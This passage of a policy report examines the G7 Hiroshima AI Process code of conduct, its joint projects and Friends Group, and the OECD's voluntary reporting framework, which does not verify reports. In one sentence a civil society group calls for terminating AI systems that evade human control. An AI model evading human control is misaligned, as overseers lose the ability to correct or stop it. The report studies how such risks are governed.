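The code also does little to protect rights. It says organisations "should respect" human rights, but it gives people harmed by AI systems no right to an explanation, a complaint or compensation. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that the G7 discuss cheap and fast ways to settle disputes, and perhaps shift the burden of proof away from victims. They also want special limits on governments' use of AI, including a clear legal basis and independent oversight.

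The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, doubts that any voluntary text is enough. In a June 2025 statement to G7 leaders, reproduced in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, it welcomed the process but asked for enforceable laws, bans on AI that violates human rights, and a duty to terminate systems that evade human control. The code has no duty to halt, and the termination duty would address this only after a system had escaped control.

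The main defence of the code is that eight parties with such different approaches to regulation could not have agreed on anything more exact. Habuka and Socol de la Osa see the code as a possible bridge between those approaches. They compared it with a leading document from each jurisdiction and found a large overlap. The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the EU's document was a law, the American, British and Canadian ones were voluntary, and Japan's guidelines had copied the G7's principles. It shows that governments were giving developers similar advice, which is easier than agreeing on requirements.

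The defence is convincing for the omission of thresholds and a duty to halt, which would have forced the G7 to settle in a few months what the EU was still negotiating internally. It is much less convincing for the omission of a glossary, a template for transparency reports and a common form for reporting incidents. None of these would have required any member to change its laws, and the G7 could have added them later without reopening the political agreement.

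### A living document that has not changed

The G7 called the code a "living document" and promised to review and update it "as necessary", with further consultations, but set no date. It does not appear to have revised the text since 30 October 2023. CAIDP's list of the process's documents, which runs to spring 2026, contains only the original version of the code. The G7 has instead worked on how the OECD monitors the code's voluntary adoption. In 2024, the OECD updated its AI Principles, which the G7 had based the code on.

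The G7's code still covers new models, but its actions are becoming outdated. It doesn't cover two things that the EU's experts included in the 2025 safety chapter. One is access for independent evaluators to a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. The other is safeguards for AI agents that deal with one another, such as ways for agents to identify themselves.

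## Joint projects, outreach and the monitoring of the code

On 1 December 2023, the G7 ministers promised to continue joint projects, seek support from other governments and work out how to monitor the code. Progress on outreach and monitoring is easier to see than progress on the projects.

### The joint projects

The best-known project was the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI. The OECD, GPAI, UNESCO and other partners were to collect and test ideas for promoting trust and countering disinformation. The G7 ministers named the challenge in their work plan as a way to continue the projects under Italy's presidency. It does not appear in CAIDP's timeline of the Hiroshima process, which runs to March 2026, or in the action plan that the process's supporters adopted that month. The partners could have continued it outside the G7, so its absence from these documents does not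 mean it produced nothing.

The ministers also listed two existing initiatives. The United States and the EU had arranged to do joint research on AI and computing for the public good, and American, British and Canadian donors had formed a partnership on AI for international development. The ministers set no task or deadline for either, and any results would be hard to credit to the framework because both predate it.

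In December 2023, Japan proposed a third GPAI expert centre, in addition to those in Montreal and Paris. It opened in Tokyo on 1 July 2024 inside Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. According to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025), its first international conference drew more than 170 participants from 41 countries in May 2025. Participants proposed a detailed map of how AI governance frameworks, including the Hiroshima process, overlap and conflict. They also proposed "living labs" to share good practice with the Global South, a consortium to build datasets for neglected languages, and easier access to safety tools for open-source AI. These projects were still only plans when the centre reported them to GPAI's plenary in June 2025.

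None of the workshop's four themes matched the subject that the ministers had singled out in 2023. They had expected the projects to promote the evaluation of provenance mechanisms, which let users trace content to its source, and of labels that identify AI-generated content. The nearest equivalent in the 2026 action plan is a seminar that Adobe proposed to hold later that year with companies such as Sony, Nikon and Canon on Content Credentials, a method of attaching a record of origin to a file. Because the companies would be presenting their own technology, the seminar would not be the evaluation that the ministers had expected. The OECD (2025) found that the use of watermarks, cryptographic signatures and similar tools remained limited outside some large firms.

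### The Friends Group and its partners

Japan has led the outreach. Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD ministerial meeting in May 2024. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* put its initial membership at more than 49 countries and regions. By October 2025 the group had 57 countries and the EU, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam but not China, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). Companies and international bodies can join a parallel Partners' Community, which began with 16 organisations in February 2025 and had 27 by January 2026.

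Both grew quickly after that. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 66 countries and regions and 38 partner organisations as of March 2026. But governments commit to little by joining, because the group is a voluntary framework for countries that support "the spirit" of the process. Only 34 members attended the March meeting in Tokyo.

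The meeting's main result was an action plan for the coming year, published by the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026). The plan collects voluntary offers of uneven value. Singapore and Japan offered to compare the code with the AI governance guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and the World Bank planned AI courses in Japan for members. Several companies mainly described what they were already doing. Autodesk, for instance, listed more than 40 transparency cards it had published about AI features in its products.

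### From a promised proposal to a questionnaire

The G7 strengthened its earlier promise to draft a monitoring proposal when its ministers met in Verona and Trento, Italy, in March 2024. In the Trento declaration of 15 March, which CAIDP quotes, they agreed to "identify, develop, and introduce" monitoring tools. The tools were only for organisations that commit to the code voluntarily, so a developer could avoid monitoring by not signing up.

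The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from businesses, universities and civil society groups, and piloted it between 9 July and 6 September 2024. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), published on the British government's website, 20 organisations from 10 countries took part. None came from France or Italy, which held the G7 presidency. The G7 then planned to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, remove duplication and build an online form. The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, fourteen months after the original promise.

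### How a report works

The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven parts. The table follows the description in Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington.

| Part | What the organisation describes |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | How it classifies risks and tests its systems |
| 2. Risk management and information security | How it protects data quality, privacy, intellectual property and its systems |
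| 3. Transparency reporting | Which reports and technical documents it publishes |
| 4. Governance and incident management | Who is responsible, how it trains staff and how it responds to incidents |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | How it tells people that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content |
| 6. Research and investment | What it does to advance safety research and reduce risks to society |
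| 7. Human and global interests | How it supports digital literacy and socially useful AI |

An organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if its home country belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the OECD's AI Principles. This rule fits poorly with the G7's outreach. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the rule excluded organisations from 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus) might qualify through their EU membership.

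Organisations must answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes the answers in full and lists the organisation under a "HAIP Brand" (short for Hiroshima AI Process). Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check only that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, and do not verify the substance of the answers. If Larch, the invented developer from the previous section, reported that outsiders test all its models, the OECD would check that the link to its testing policy works but not whether any tests took place.

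The OECD may remove an organisation from the list if it turns out to be ineligible, goes more than a year without submitting a new report, or ignores a request for further information. It may also remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. Only the last of these grounds concerns a developer's conduct. Since the staff do not verify reports, they would probably learn of such an inconsistency from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee.

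### The first reports and three studies of them

The OECD had published 19 reports by the beginning of May 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists participants ranging from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to a South Korean preparatory school. By late November, there were 24 reports. Bogen and colleagues counted nine from Japanese organisations, seven from American ones and eight from organisations in six other countries. Eighteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees, three from medium-sized ones and three from firms with fewer than ten people.

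The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a working paper published in September 2025. According to the summary of its main findings in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Consumer-facing companies tended to publish documents about their models, while companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Because the findings are based on organisations' own accounts, they are better evidence of which practices companies consider respectable than of how well those practices work.

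For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, researchers in Japan, interviewed representatives of 11 of the first 19 participating organisations about the process. Seven of the 11 organisations were Japanese and four were American. The interviews took place online and lasted 30 to 45 minutes each. Most of the interviewees had written their company's report, and the researchers promised them all anonymity. In June 2025, the researchers presented their findings at a meeting with officials, academics and most of the interviewees.

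The interviewees had written for different readers: international bodies, regulators, business customers, the general public and their own colleagues. Many found the questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give, or whether to describe a particular model or the whole company. Many also valued filling in the form because it made departments in their companies talk to one another. But when the researchers showed the meeting a sample ranking of reports, some participants objected strongly.

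Ema and colleagues suggested that each organisation state its intended audience at the start of its report, and that the OECD make the questionnaire shorter and more structured. They later produced a guide with worksheets, the *HAIP Handbook* (2025). They had evidence only from organisations that had already chosen to report, so they could learn little from it about why others did not.

Bogen and colleagues, who worked mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States, carried out the broadest of the three studies. They read all 24 reports, interviewed designers of the framework, companies and civil society groups, and received 110 survey responses. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent the whole AI community. Even in this group, about half knew of the framework but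 not in detail.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information on particular models, and one focused mainly on models. Most gave few figures, such as error rates, and did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Bogen and colleagues partly attributed this to questions of the form "Does your organization do X?", which invite a general yes. They also found that some leading model developers, which could have given the most detail, relied heavily on links to their own policy documents. A company can change a linked page later, which makes it harder to compare its practices from year to year.

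Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, and one of the study's authors had joined Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. The study's criticism of large developers suggests that these ties did little to soften its findings.

### Whether anyone should check the reports

The loose format widened participation. Some of the Japanese study's interviewees said the definition of advanced AI was broad enough to include small language models and AI agents. A school or a telephone company would also have had little to report on a form written only for the developers of the largest models. But the format also made the reports hard to compare. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) likewise attributed part of the wide variation among them to the unstructured form.

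The OECD could recover much of this comparability without excluding anyone by asking different questions of organisations with different roles. Participants requested this, and Bogen and colleagues recommended it. Companies may still resist the most useful comparisons, since a company with weaker practices than its rivals gains little from making the gap obvious.

Verification is a separate problem, because even a perfectly standardised report can be false. The participants argue mainly that ranking would penalise honesty, since a company that admits to a weakness would score below one that leaves it out. Ema and colleagues add that companies would write their reports to raise their scores. These are good reasons not to rank self-written reports, but they do not apply to checking facts. Checks would help honest companies by making it riskier for their competitors to exaggerate.

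Ema and colleagues accept that disclosures need verification, but suggest leaving audits to schemes outside the reporting framework. This might keep more companies in the voluntary framework, but it leaves readers without assurance until somebody sets up such audits. Bogen and colleagues propose the more modest step of providing more information on whether outsiders have audited any part of a report, who they were, when they did it and what they found. The OECD would not have to audit anyone, and readers could tell which claims rest only on the company's word.

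### Version 2.0 and the second round

The G7 ministers asked the OECD in December 2025 to make the published reports easier to understand. The OECD tested a revised questionnaire with organisations from seven countries and launched it in Paris on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), version 2.0 distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, which makes it possible to count how many organisations report a practice.

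The new version may also save European companies some work. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. It found that 80% of the questions relate to requirements under the EU's AI Act or its code of practice, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, match the requirements strongly or partly. A company that complies with EU law could therefore reuse much of its evidence but would still have to write a separate report.

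The OECD did not add verification. It now states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication.

More than 50 organisations pledged to use version 2.0, and the OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for inclusion in its next review. It received 31 between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, and published them together on 2 October. Four more followed in November. The table counts the reports on the OECD's list by country.

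| Country | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The increase equals the number of French reports, which rose from none to ten in the year France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from 2025 reported again. Only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged to use the new version had done so by the end of November.

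Among the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have reported in both years, and Google probably has too. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have never reported, nor has any Chinese developer. The absence of Meta and Mistral is surprising because both were among the 17 organisations that helped design the original questionnaire, and Mistral also pledged to use version 2.0. Amazon made the same pledge but has not reported since October 2025, so it has passed the twelve-month limit.

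The OECD has not yet published its next full review, which will now cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027, four and a half months after the original deadline, but its staff have begun to publish early findings. *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of these reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight, including a firm with fewer than ten employees, described assessments that go beyond the model to cover the tools it can use, the data it can reach, the systems it connects to and the like.
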